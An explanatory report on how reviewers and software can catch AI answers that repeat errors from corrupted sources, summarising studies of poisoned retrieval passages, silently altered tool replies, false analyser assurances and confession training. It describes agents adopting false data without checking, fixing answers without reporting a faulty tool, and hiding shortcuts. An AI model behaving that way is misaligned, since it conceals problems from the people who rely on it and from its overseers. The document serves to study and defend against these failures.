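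The opposite mistake is more dangerous when an answer inherits errors from its sources. The review *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns that viewers may take a credible provenance record as proof that the content is true. Records also vary in strength because some signing systems are more secure than others. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), designers have no guidance yet on how to show users this difference.

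An edit history could help the nurse more than any other kind of provenance, because it can show exactly which number changed. She would know what to look up if she saw a line such as "starting dose changed from 15 mg to 45 mg on Tuesday". She couldn't tell from that line that the new dose was wrong, since hospitals change doses for good reasons and a proper update would leave much the same history. She would also need to know who made the change and why. Feng and colleagues tested images and videos, where viewers can often see that a combined picture is fake once the panel reveals the edit, whereas a wrong number doesn't look wrong just because the reader knows it was changed.

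### An independent source beside the answer

The most direct way to expose an inherited error is to show the reviewer what another source says. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test so far. Its 560 participants each rated nine AI answers to everyday questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum. Three were correct, three had minor errors and three had major ones. A minor error might be that swallowed gum often blocks the intestines, and a major one that it wraps around the organs and causes uncontrollable laughter.

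One group saw only the answers. Another saw the top three Google results beside each answer, and a third had to run a search themselves. These are their average ratings of accuracy, from 1 to 5:

| | Answer only | Three results shown | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor errors | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major errors | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

The search results made people more sceptical of wrong answers without making them more sceptical of right ones. The gap in ratings between correct answers and those with minor errors was 0.32 points without search results, 0.62 with them, and 0.74 when people searched for themselves. People shown search results still rated answers with minor errors above the middle of the scale, so many of them must have missed the errors or thought them unimportant.

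How Nahar and colleagues chose the results matters as much as where they put them. They searched for the question, not the AI's answer, so an error in the answer couldn't affect the results. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the passages came from a search that included the answer. A display for the nurse should search for the question alone, leaving "45 mg" out of the query.

Good results were also easy to find, with about 91% of the searches in both groups returning at least one correct answer. In the online search experiments by Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, where some people got poor results, searching made false news more believable. A display that finds its sources automatically could have the same effect, and placing it beside the answer might make bad results look official. For drug doses, a hospital could avoid much of this risk by choosing a standard reference in advance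 and always showing its entry.

Nahar and colleagues didn't test inherited errors, because the models had made up the mistakes themselves and the answers cited no sources. With an inherited error, the nurse would see a cited page that gives 45 mg and a reference that gives 15 mg. In the earlier example, opening the altered page lowered her estimate of the chance that the answer was wrong from 70% to 19%. Suppose the reference would show 15 mg in 98% of cases where 45 mg was wrong, and in 2% of cases where it was right. Seeing 15 mg should then raise her estimate to (0.19 × 0.98) / (0.19 × 0.98 + 0.81 × 0.02), or about 92%. It is unknown whether real reviewers would change their minds nearly that much. They might trust the hospital's own page, or whichever source they read first.

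Pointing out the conflict may not be enough, either. In *Show me the evidence*, some participants read explanations of the AI's certainty that listed phrases from two documents that agreed or conflicted with the claim. They used 32.1% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 39.5% for people given ordinary explanations and 35.5% for people given none. These differences could be due to chance. Some participants found the lists, which quoted fragments as short as two words, contradictory and confusing. Two doses shown side by side, each with a source and a date, would be much easier to understand.

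Reviewers can also get a second opinion from another chatbot. Yazan (2026) found that people who consulted additional AI sources judged a chatbot's answers more accurately, while those who used ordinary web search did not. Participants chose how to check, so those who consulted other AI sources may simply have been more careful. Two chatbots can also retrieve the same altered page and give the same wrong dose.

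Developers may be reluctant to build these displays. Participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues liked the AI less when they had search results to compare it with (3.34 out of 5, against 3.55 without). They had more to read, and they found out that some of the answers were wrong. A company that sells an assistant faces users' lower opinion of it immediately, while the benefit goes mostly to users who avoid an error they might never have known about.

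Omissions would need a more elaborate display. If someone deleted the warning about kidney disease from the guideline, an independent reference would still contain it, but the nurse would have to notice the difference herself. Software could point it out. Łajewska and Balog tested a simple version of this, using notes about missing topics, which moved people from the weaker answer to the better one in 19 of 100 comparisons. Those notes described what the AI had left out of its answer. To find a warning missing from the source, the software would have to compare the source with another document that still had it.

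## Can the AI, or a second AI, warn the reviewer?

An AI can warn a reviewer about a corrupted source only if it has some information that the source is wrong. Sometimes a model has that information and leaves it out of the answer, which better reporting could fix. But if the source has fooled the model, the model will honestly report that everything looks fine. In 77 recorded runs where AI agents received false data, only one agent openly pointed out a problem. A second AI can help mainly if it reads something the first one didn't.

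### Two reasons for silence

Suppose the nurse's AI assistant learned in training that the drug's starting dose is 15 mg, then retrieves the altered guideline. It may detect the difference while working on the answer and still write "45 mg a day" without mentioning it. The nurse could have learned of the conflict from a self-report, the model's own statement about its doubts or its sources.

Now suppose the drug is new and the assistant learned nothing about it in training. The dose of 45 mg is plausible and fits the rest of the page. If the nurse asks whether the assistant has any doubts, it can truthfully answer no, so training it to be more honest wouldn't change its answer.

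The nurse can't tell these cases apart, because she gets the same confident sentence in both. Developers can, to some extent, by asking the model about the source in a separate step. If the model then identifies the problem, it could have warned her; otherwise, it needs other evidence to detect the problem.

### Agents that received false data

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) tested AI agents that answer questions about small tables of data. In one task, the agent had to find the store with the highest revenue. Its tool correctly found Store B, with $450,000, but the researchers' software changed the reply to Store A before the agent saw it. The table stayed correct, so an agent that rechecked the rows could discover the mistake.

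On 118 tasks, agents using an OpenAI model succeeded 92% to 99% of the time when all replies were accurate and 59% to 67% of the time when the researchers tried to corrupt one. When false data did reach the agent, it adopted the false answer without checking in 27% to 53% of runs, depending on the software framework around the model. This rate also varied by model, averaging 62% for GPT-5.4-mini and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a smaller set of numerical tasks.

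Two people also read the logs of a separate set of runs, including the 77 in which false data reached the agent. Many of these runs used one of the remedies described below, so their results are probably better than those from ordinary use. The categories overlap.

| What the agent did | Runs (of 77) |
|---|---|
| Looked at the data again | 64 |
| Recovered the correct answer | 60 |
| Adopted the false answer | 14 |
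| Openly flagged a problem | 1 |

Four of the 14 agents that adopted the false answer had checked first. Nearly all the agents that recovered gave the right answer without mentioning that a tool had returned a wrong one. This doesn't harm the person who asked, but the next person to use the tool gets no warning, and nobody knows the tool needs repair.

The most successful remedy was to run the task twice and keep the second answer. With Claude Haiku 4.5, this raised success on the corrupted tasks from 89% to 100%. Giving the second run the first answer and telling it to verify it produced only 90%, and adding a checklist produced 97%. The second attempt roughly doubled the time, from 17 to 36 seconds.

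However, the researchers had corrupted only one reply, so the second run could read clean data. In a separate test with three public tables, they controlled the data used in the second attempt. All 48 retries were correct when the data was clean, and none of 48 were correct when the target value was corrupted again. Asking the agent to review its earlier work gave almost the same results, 47 of 48 and none of 48. The nurse's guideline is like the second condition, because the page gives 45 mg every time the assistant opens it.

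### When the model remembers something different

A model can remember the correct answer from training when a source is wrong, but models often follow the source anyway. Yigit-Sert asked GPT-4o 100 factual questions, and it answered 74 correctly from memory. It got 57% of those 74 wrong after reading three false passages about each question, and 42% wrong after reading one false passage and two accurate ones. The false passages may not explain all of these errors, since it also got 38% wrong with Wikipedia passages that were supposed to be accurate. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer models may be better at keeping their correct answers.

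Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, gave five agents, also built on models from 2024, claims that fact-checkers had already judged. The agents made few mistakes with ordinary search results. The researchers then poisoned one, three or five of the ten passages in the results:

| Poisoned passages (of 10) | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% |
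| 1 | 40.2% |
| 3 | 55.8% |
| 5 | 57.9% |

These figures exclude cases where the agent declined to give a verdict. Most of the damage came from the first poisoned passage, when nine others were still available. A system that retrieves both a good source and a bad one can therefore still choose the bad one.

The agents did show something like suspicion, but it depended on how a passage was written. False passages in the neutral style of a news agency misled them 54.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% for formal ones full of citations and 36.9% for vague rumours. The agents also misjudged 14.5% of true claims when the wording was cautious, such as "results suggest", but 6.8% of the same claims when it was confident. Cautious wording didn't make false claims easier to detect. Warnings based on this kind of suspicion would flag a lot of careful science and probably miss the altered guideline,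 because its error is a number in a table and not a change in writing style.

The conflict can also go the other way, with a correct document and a wrong belief already in the conversation. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) recorded wrong answers that four open models had given from memory. They then gave the models passages containing the right answer, with or without the earlier wrong answer in the conversation. When the wrong answer appeared as a confident earlier reply, the accuracy of Nvidia's Nemotron fell by 16.1 percentage points. When the user insisted on the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

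A reviewer who asks an AI to double-check a claim should therefore avoid suggesting the answer. "What is the starting dose?" is a better question than "I'm certain it's 45 mg, can you confirm?", particularly if the model has found a page that gives the right dose.

### Reassuring claims get less scrutiny

A model sometimes doesn't check its evidence even when it could discover that the evidence is false. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to judge whether pieces of code had a security flaw. Each model read the code with notes from an automated analyser. The researchers added false assurances to some flawed code, such as a note that a missing safety check was there, and false alarms to some repaired code, claiming that the check was missing. The model could test either claim by reading the code.

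A DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. False assurances lowered its detection of real flaws by 11 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations, and lowered detection by 13 to 19 points for four of seven other models. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any model.

Liu and Gao then asked the DeepSeek model, in a separate step, to check each claim against the code. It now refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So the model could refute false assurances nearly as well as false alarms when it checked them, but it seldom checked them without being asked. A note that the work is done gives a model a reason to move on instead of searching the code, as it would if told that something was missing.

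Telling the model to be sceptical as part of the main task did not reliably help. The most promising instruction raised accuracy when false assurances were present from 64% to 82% on the code used to choose that instruction. On new code, accuracy rose from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted the false assurance didn't help.

The separate check worked better. One call to the model tested every claim against the code, and a second call made the final judgment using a list of the claims that failed. In a test planned in advance, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54% to 66% on cases with false assurances, without lowering it on cases with true notes. For a Qwen model, the gain was half as large and could be due to chance. However, the DeepSeek model's check also wrongly rejected 45% of the analyser's true concerns.

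These models had the code itself as a reference. A separate check of the nurse's answer would need an equivalent, such as a standard drug reference.

### How a model can report its doubts

Developers can ask for doubts in several forms, which differ in how much they tell the reviewer.

The simplest warning is the model's stated confidence, given as a percentage or in words such as "probably". Ideally, answers marked 80% would be right 80% of the time. But a false passage can raise a model's confidence because it appears to settle the question. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of wrong answers from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive). Those that followed false passages averaged 1.6 points higher than those that followed accurate ones, so a reviewer looking for hesitant wording would have tended to miss them. One person rated a small number of answers, but the difference covers most of the scale.

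A note on conflicting sources is more useful because it shows the reviewer what to check. The assistant might write that the hospital guideline lists 45 mg while a national reference lists 15 mg, with the date of each. The nurse then doesn't have to trust the model's judgment about which is right. But this only works if the system finds both documents and the model mentions the one it didn't use. Tao and Yin's agents almost never gave this kind of information unprompted.

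Abstention means declining to answer. Developers have made a lot of progress here, but it varies by company. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, models can decline questions they don't know. The company, which compares AI models, calculates a "hallucination rate" that is really a measure of guessing:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

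A model's guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it either gets wrong or declines, so a model that gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 50%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. The testers have since removed questions that had become too easy, so those figures aren't directly comparable with current ones. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 now have the lowest rate, 4%.

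Knowing a lot and admitting ignorance are different abilities. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. But LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has the lowest guessing rate after the Gemini models, at 8%.

A low guessing rate would do little to help the nurse, because the test measures what models do when they don't know the answer, and a corrupted source supplies one. In experiments by Pagadala and colleagues, when the passages were on the right topic but lacked the answer, models abstained in anywhere from under 1% of responses (Nemotron) to 58% (Google's Gemma). When the passages contained the answer, no model abstained in more than 2.4% of responses. Those passages were accurate, but an altered guideline also contains a clear answer, so a model that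 abstains only when it can't find an answer would not abstain.

The last form is a separate report on how the model behaved. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a version of GPT-5 to write such a report, called a "confession", after its answer. The confession covers whether the model followed its instructions and where it fell short. Training rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it could lower the reward for the main answer, so the model had no incentive to hide a shortcut to protect its score. When the model's answers contained lies or left out shortcomings, it often admitted this in the confession.

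A confession could help if the assistant had noticed the conflict between 15 mg and 45 mg and ignored it, or had cited a page it never opened. It can't reveal an error the assistant didn't detect, so it wouldn't help if the assistant found the altered page, read it carefully and copied the number correctly.

### Comparing documents for contradictions

A system can look for trouble without relying on the model's doubts by comparing the documents with one another. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, describe a method that searches for the largest group of documents that don't contradict each other. If the nurse's system had retrieved five pages about her drug, the method would work like this:

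1. A language model answers the question five times, using one page each time. Suppose the answers are 15, 15, 15, 45 and 45 mg.
2. A smaller model compares each of the ten pairs of answers. If it puts the probability of a contradiction at 50% or more, the software records a conflict between those two pages. Here there are six conflicts.
3. The software finds the largest set of pages with no conflicts between them, which is the three that give 15 mg.
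4. The language model writes the final answer from those three pages alone.

The software treats the pages as points in a graph, with a line between any two that conflict. It then finds a "maximum independent set", the largest set of pages in which no two conflict. With up to about 20 pages, a computer can try every combination.

Shen and colleagues prove that the probability of the method keeping out every poisoned page approaches 100% as the number of pages grows. They assume that an attacker controls at most a fifth of the pages and that the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes. With a perfect checker, the method is certain to work as long as fewer than half of the pages are poisoned. The checker they used was about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. In their experiments, the method resisted attacks better than earlier methods did.

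When most of the pages are poisoned, the method discards the correct ones. If three of the nurse's five pages gave 45 mg, for example, the software would throw out the other two. An even split is also dangerous, because the software breaks ties in favour of the pages that ranked highest in the search. That rule makes sense against an attacker who can only alter obscure pages. But here the altered dose is in the hospital's own guideline, which would probably rank first, so with two pages on each side, the software would keep the altered dose.

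Copies can create a false majority. Suppose each page has a 10% chance of giving the wrong dose, and all the wrong pages give the same one. If the five pages are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

If all five are copies of a single page, the chance is still 10%. The software would then find no contradictions, and the answer would look unusually well supported.

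A legitimate update can also make the majority wrong. If the hospital lowered the dose last spring, four old pages might still give 45 mg while one new page gives 15 mg. The method would discard the only up-to-date page. Shen and colleagues list ambiguous questions and questions with no consistent majority among the method's limitations. For example, two different doses could both be correct if one is for children.

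The method is designed to repair the answer, which it can do without showing the user that the documents disagreed. For a reviewer, that disagreement may be the most valuable thing the software finds. Showing both doses would help her even when the majority is wrong, because a single page giving 15 mg would be a reason to look further.

### Checkers that share the error

The easiest second opinion to build is an automatic citation check, in which another model compares the answer with the cited page. If the page gives the wrong dose, the check will approve an answer that repeats it, as would a person doing the same check. Using a model from another company doesn't help, because it reads the same page.

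An AI checker that works from memory may catch the error, but different models' training data tends to have the same gaps. The standard dose of a common drug appears in many training documents, but a local hospital's rule for a rare drug may appear in none.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found a related weakness within a single model. They had an AI plant errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions. In one example, the AI removed the condition from a command for deleting inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. When asked to improve the faulty answers, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% without help and 95.6% after a simulated user explained how to fix the problem.

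The researchers also showed Gemini 3 Flash two versions of an answer, one with an error and one with that error corrected. It chose the corrected version 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error unaided, and 72.2% of the time when it needed the user's help to fix it. The errors a model can't fix alone are also harder for it to recognise, even when it sees the correction. A second copy of the same model is therefore a weaker check than its average accuracy suggests.

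Shared gaps in knowledge can remove most of the benefit of a second checker. Suppose each of two models misses 20% of altered doses. If their misses are independent, both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But suppose neither model knows anything about 15% of the doses, so both miss all of those, and each independently misses 5.9% of the rest. Each model still misses 20% overall, but together they miss about 15.3% (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059²). The second model then reduces misses by less than a quarter, compared with four-fifths if all the misses were independent.

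Giving the second model a different source is more likely to help than replacing it with a different model. Even a fairly weak model with a current drug reference could catch the altered dose by comparing the two doses.

### What people do with an AI's criticism

A warning also has to change the reviewer's decision. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed people political headlines with fact-checks written by an AI. The AI correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks, unlike those written by humans, didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

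The AI's mistakes were part of the reason. People believed true headlines less when the AI wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when it gave an uncertain verdict. The second effect suggests that honest uncertainty may not protect reviewers, because people may treat "I can't tell whether this is false" as mild support for the claim. A nurse who read that the assistant was "not certain" about 45 mg might take that as routine caution.

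In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had 80 paid participants check claims using AI explanations or search results. People who read the AI's explanations worked faster than those who used search results and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Explanations that argued both for and against the claim reduced this over-reliance, but people still did no better than with search results. Showing an explanation and search results together was no better than showing search results alone.

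Criticism of specific faults has worked better, at least for code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of AI-written programs. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

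Programmers can filter this way because they can check the line in question for the fault. A critique that cites an independent reference likewise gives the nurse something to check. A critique that only defends the answer can do harm. When Irons and colleagues had an AI explain why answers were right, people missed more than half of the wrong ones. In all of these experiments, people could check the claims or code against sound evidence, so the results don't show how reviewers would handle a critic misled by a corrupted page.

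### What 114 flags do to a reviewer

Even a good warning system produces mostly false alarms when corrupted answers are rare. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 repeat an error from a corrupted source and 980 are correct. A second AI flags 80% of the corrupted answers and 10% of the correct ones:

- Corrupted answers flagged: 20 × 0.80 = 16
- Correct answers flagged: 980 × 0.10 = 98
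- Total flagged: 114

Only 16 of the 114 flagged answers (14%) are corrupted. The reviewer investigates about six correct answers for every corrupted one, and four other corrupted answers get no flag.

The flags would still save a perfectly patient reviewer a lot of work. If it takes five minutes to check an answer against an independent reference, checking the 114 flagged answers would take nine and a half hours, or about 36 minutes for each corrupted answer found. Checking all 1,000 answers would take 83 hours, or more than four hours for each corrupted answer found.

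Real reviewers may lose patience with false alarms. The chance that ten flags in a row are all false is about 22%, so most people who use this system will soon see such a run. They may then want stronger evidence before rejecting an answer, or check each flag more quickly, as in the earlier experiments on rare targets. If they dismiss half of the real warnings, they will catch eight of the 20 corrupted answers, although the AI detected 16. Liu and Gao point out that false alarms are a main reason programmers give for not using code analysers.

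The number of false alarms depends mostly on how the checker treats correct answers. The table keeps its detection rate at 80%:

| Corrupted answers per 1,000 | False-alarm rate | Answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 114 | 14% |
| 20 | 2% | 36 | 45% |
| 5 | 10% | 104 | 4% |
| 5 | 2% | 24 | 17% |

Cutting false alarms from 10% to 2% reduces the reviewer's workload far more than a better detection rate could. If the checker caught all 20 corrupted answers but still had a 10% false-alarm rate, only 17% of its flags would be right. With the 48% false-alarm rate of the AI agents in Choi and colleagues' experiment, it would flag 470 of the 980 correct answers.

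The table also shows why a checker's test results can mislead a buyer. About four in five flags from NYU Langone's medical screen were correct in its test, but that share would fall wherever errors are rarer. If a hospital improved its documents and reduced corrupted answers from 20 per 1,000 to five, a smaller share of flags would be correct, even though the checker hadn't changed.

By contrast, reviewers will be tempted to trust the 886 unflagged answers, and they will nearly always be right to, because only four are corrupted. But the checker missed those four, and they may well be the hardest for a person to catch too. The missing flag gives the reviewer one more reason to approve them, much as some people in HAT-Lab felt safer after an alert even though they had missed the attack.

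## How can review be organised to catch more of these errors?

Making people think before they accept an AI's answer can reduce mistakes, but to catch errors inherited from a source, the organisation also has to have someone check the answer against an independent reference. When that person finds a bad document, the organisation can also correct every other answer that relied on it.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

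A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a decision and makes people think before going on. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea on AI advice with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but in a quarter of the meals it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates.

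The researchers tried three forcing designs. Some people had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their minds. Others waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. In the comparison groups, people got the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI. These are the results for choosing which ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong:

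| Design | Followed the AI | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing helped, but people without AI still did much better on these meals. For the full decision, which included the replacement, people followed the AI's wrong advice 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The three designs also didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

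Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy hard thinking. That was true of the full decision, but both groups improved by nearly the same amount in choosing the ingredient to remove. People who enjoy hard thinking went from 8% to 29%, and the others went from 9% to 26%.

A 30-second wait for each of 1,000 answers adds up to more than eight hours. In that time, a reviewer could look up 100 answers in an independent reference, if each lookup takes five minutes.

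A later experiment had less clear results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five work tasks, three of them with planted errors. Some people had to identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often, and those who answered the what-if questions did so most often.

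Only the difference between those two groups was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that either exercise is better than none. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was less likely than the control group to judge the drafts correctly. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so an employer who chooses by staff preference could pick the worse exercise.

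If a nurse has to write down the dose she remembers before she sees the assistant's answer, a difference between the two gives her a reason to investigate. This won't help when she has never given the drug and has no dose to remember. It would be better to have her look up the dose in a standard reference and record it before the assistant shows its answer.

The form should also let her write "I don't know" at that point, because she may be less willing to do so later. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice almost eliminated people's willingness to withhold an answer, even though the advice was usually wrong.

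### A traffic light for physicians

A behavioural nudge changes how people see a choice but leaves them free to make it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in a registered randomised trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They had earlier found that flawed ChatGPT advice lowered trained physicians' scores. In the new trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors.

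The nudge group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical tests and a traffic light beside each recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three AI models rated their confidence in each recommendation. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

Qazi and colleagues report that physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is an average over all six cases, so it doesn't show how often physicians rejected the flawed advice. If the nudge helped only on the three flawed cases, the gain on those would be about 15 points.

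Besides encouraging caution, the traffic light also showed physicians which recommendations other models had low confidence in. The improvement may therefore have come mostly from this second opinion, and the trial didn't test the light separately from the accuracy figure. If all three models had been given the nurse's altered guideline, they might have rated 45 mg with complete confidence and produced a green light.

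### Planting test cases in live work

Airport screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, so many airports show them fake ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener spots it, and gives feedback. Under EU rules, screeners who find too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to suggestions for radar operators and factory inspectors that a psychologist described as common in 1964.

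Planted images can reveal problems that ordinary records would not show. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more planted items after ten minutes. An airport could use such results to decide when screeners need a break.

The results may overstate detection rates, though. At the airport Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners found 88% of the planted items, but they rated about a third of the images as unrealistic. In some, a planted item seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lay on top of a small purse where no terrorist would put it. Screeners would probably find a smaller share of real weapons.

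Showing that planted cases improve detection is harder than measuring detection, because airports have too few real bombs to count. Most of the evidence comes from laboratories. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in extra displays that always had a T and gave feedback on them. False alarms stayed at about 1%. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, planting raised the share of targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%.

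The benefit didn't carry over to different targets. When students searched for both Ts and Os but the researchers planted only one of the letters, the students got no better at finding the other. A hospital that planted only wrong doses might therefore not help its reviewers notice missing warnings.

Planted cases did less well in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016). Volunteers searched for simulated tumours under two systems that involved the same amount of work. In one, two people read every image, as in Australian breast screening. In the other, one person read each image, along with many planted cases that raised the share containing a tumour from 4% to 44%. The planted cases led people to find more tumours but also to raise more false alarms, with no convincing evidence that they got better at telling images with tumours from those without. Chen and Howe didn't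 recommend a clinical trial, but they cite studies in which short bursts of frequent targets did improve this ability in airport screeners and in specialists who look for cervical cancer.

Other remedies for missing rare targets have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that one research team tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only the bursts with feedback helped, and they increased false alarms.

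Feedback can also backfire if reviewers get it on every item. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments where such feedback made people more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because most of it confirmed that nothing was there. Reviewers should probably get immediate feedback only on the planted cases.

A hospital could adapt planted cases by adding prepared answers to a reviewer's queue. For the nurse's drug, the answer would give 45 mg and cite a copy of the guideline altered to give the same dose. If the copy gave a different dose, the test would measure only whether she compares the answer with its source. The pairs of guideline excerpts that Omar and colleagues wrote would be good material. The hospital would have to keep the altered copies out of the collection the assistant searches, and withdraw each planted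 answer before anyone could use it on a patient. It should also plant answers known to be correct, to measure false alarms.

Managers should be careful about judging individuals by these tests. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 40% would usually catch between 7 and 17 of 30 planted errors, so one month's results could make an average reviewer look excellent or incompetent.

Suppose the reviewer modelled earlier, with d′ = 2, checks 1,000 answers, of which 20 are corrupted. The hospital then adds 50 planted errors. If the reviewer adjusts to the new share of errors, the catch rate rises from about 17% to 37%, and the false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 1%. The reviewer would catch about four more real errors and raise about eight more false alarms. But a nurse who checks only the cited page can't tell inherited errors from correct answers, so her d′ for them would be close to zero. Planting errors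 would then only make her flag more answers at random, unless the feedback taught her to consult another source.

### Check everything lightly or a few things thoroughly?

Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers, 60 with introduced errors and 20 with inherited ones, and the hospital can spend 1,000 minutes on review. A citation check takes one minute and a check against an independent reference takes five. If reviewers never miss anything that their check could reveal, they would find:

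| Method | Answers checked | Introduced errors found | Inherited errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation check of every answer | 1,000 | 60 | 0 |
| Source check of a random sample | 200 | 12 | 4 |

The light check finds far more errors overall, so a hospital that gave it up would probably harm more patients. But software could do much of the light checking, leaving reviewers more time to check sources.

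Random samples don't have to be very large to include a corrupted answer. If 2% of answers are corrupted, the chance that 150 random answers include at least one is:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

Reviewers also have to recognise it. If they catch 40% of the corrupted answers they see, only 0.8% of the answers they review lead to a catch (2% × 40%), and the chance of at least one catch is:

1 − 0.992¹⁵⁰ ≈ 70%

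If 2% of answers were corrupted, reviewers who catch 40% of corrupted answers would have to review about 373 answers to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If nearly 5% were corrupted, they would still find nothing in 150 answers about one time in 20, so a clean sample doesn't rule out a corruption rate that high.

The 70% figure is based on reviewers having a separate 40% chance of catching each corrupted answer. If every corrupted answer comes from the same altered page, a reviewer who doesn't know the correct dose may miss them all. In the extreme case, where a reviewer either always or never recognises the error, the chance of catching any of them falls to about 38% (95% × 40%). Using several reviewers with different knowledge would help, as would requiring an independent reference for each sampled answer.

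Hospitals should sample answers as well as documents, because staff use some documents much more than others. If one document in a collection of 500 is corrupted and it supplies 2% of all answers, a random sample of 150 documents has a 30% chance of including it, while a random sample of 150 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one that relies on it. Sampling answers will rarely find an error in a document that staff almost never use, even if the error could be fatal.

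Random sampling also can't protect patients whose answers aren't selected for review. For claims that could do serious harm, such as doses, the hospital could require a second, independent source every time. It should name the acceptable references in advance, because staff in a hurry could otherwise satisfy the rule with two copies of the same page. It also needs to specify who decides when the sources disagree.

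### Checking the documents themselves

If the nurse's guideline supplies 200 answers a month, checking its doses once takes less work than checking every answer. Before adding the page to the assistant's collection, a pharmacist could compare every dose with a standard reference, which would catch a typing error. Software could deal with tampering by blocking the page if anyone changed it without approval, and with outdated advice by removing the page on a set date unless someone had reviewed it again.

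The pharmacist needs to compare the numbers with another source, line by line. The peer reviewers' low catch rate in the *BMJ* trial suggests that asking an expert to read the page isn't enough.

Vetting also limits what the assistant can answer. Nobody can vet the whole web, so the hospital would have to restrict the assistant to approved documents, at least for questions about treatment. If the approved collection is too small, staff may instead ask a public chatbot, whose sources the hospital can't control.

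Adding a second reviewer may help less than managers expect, because people can miss the same errors as each other, just as AI models can. Chen and Howe cite evidence that when one person misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too, and Becker and colleagues describe mixed results from using two readers.

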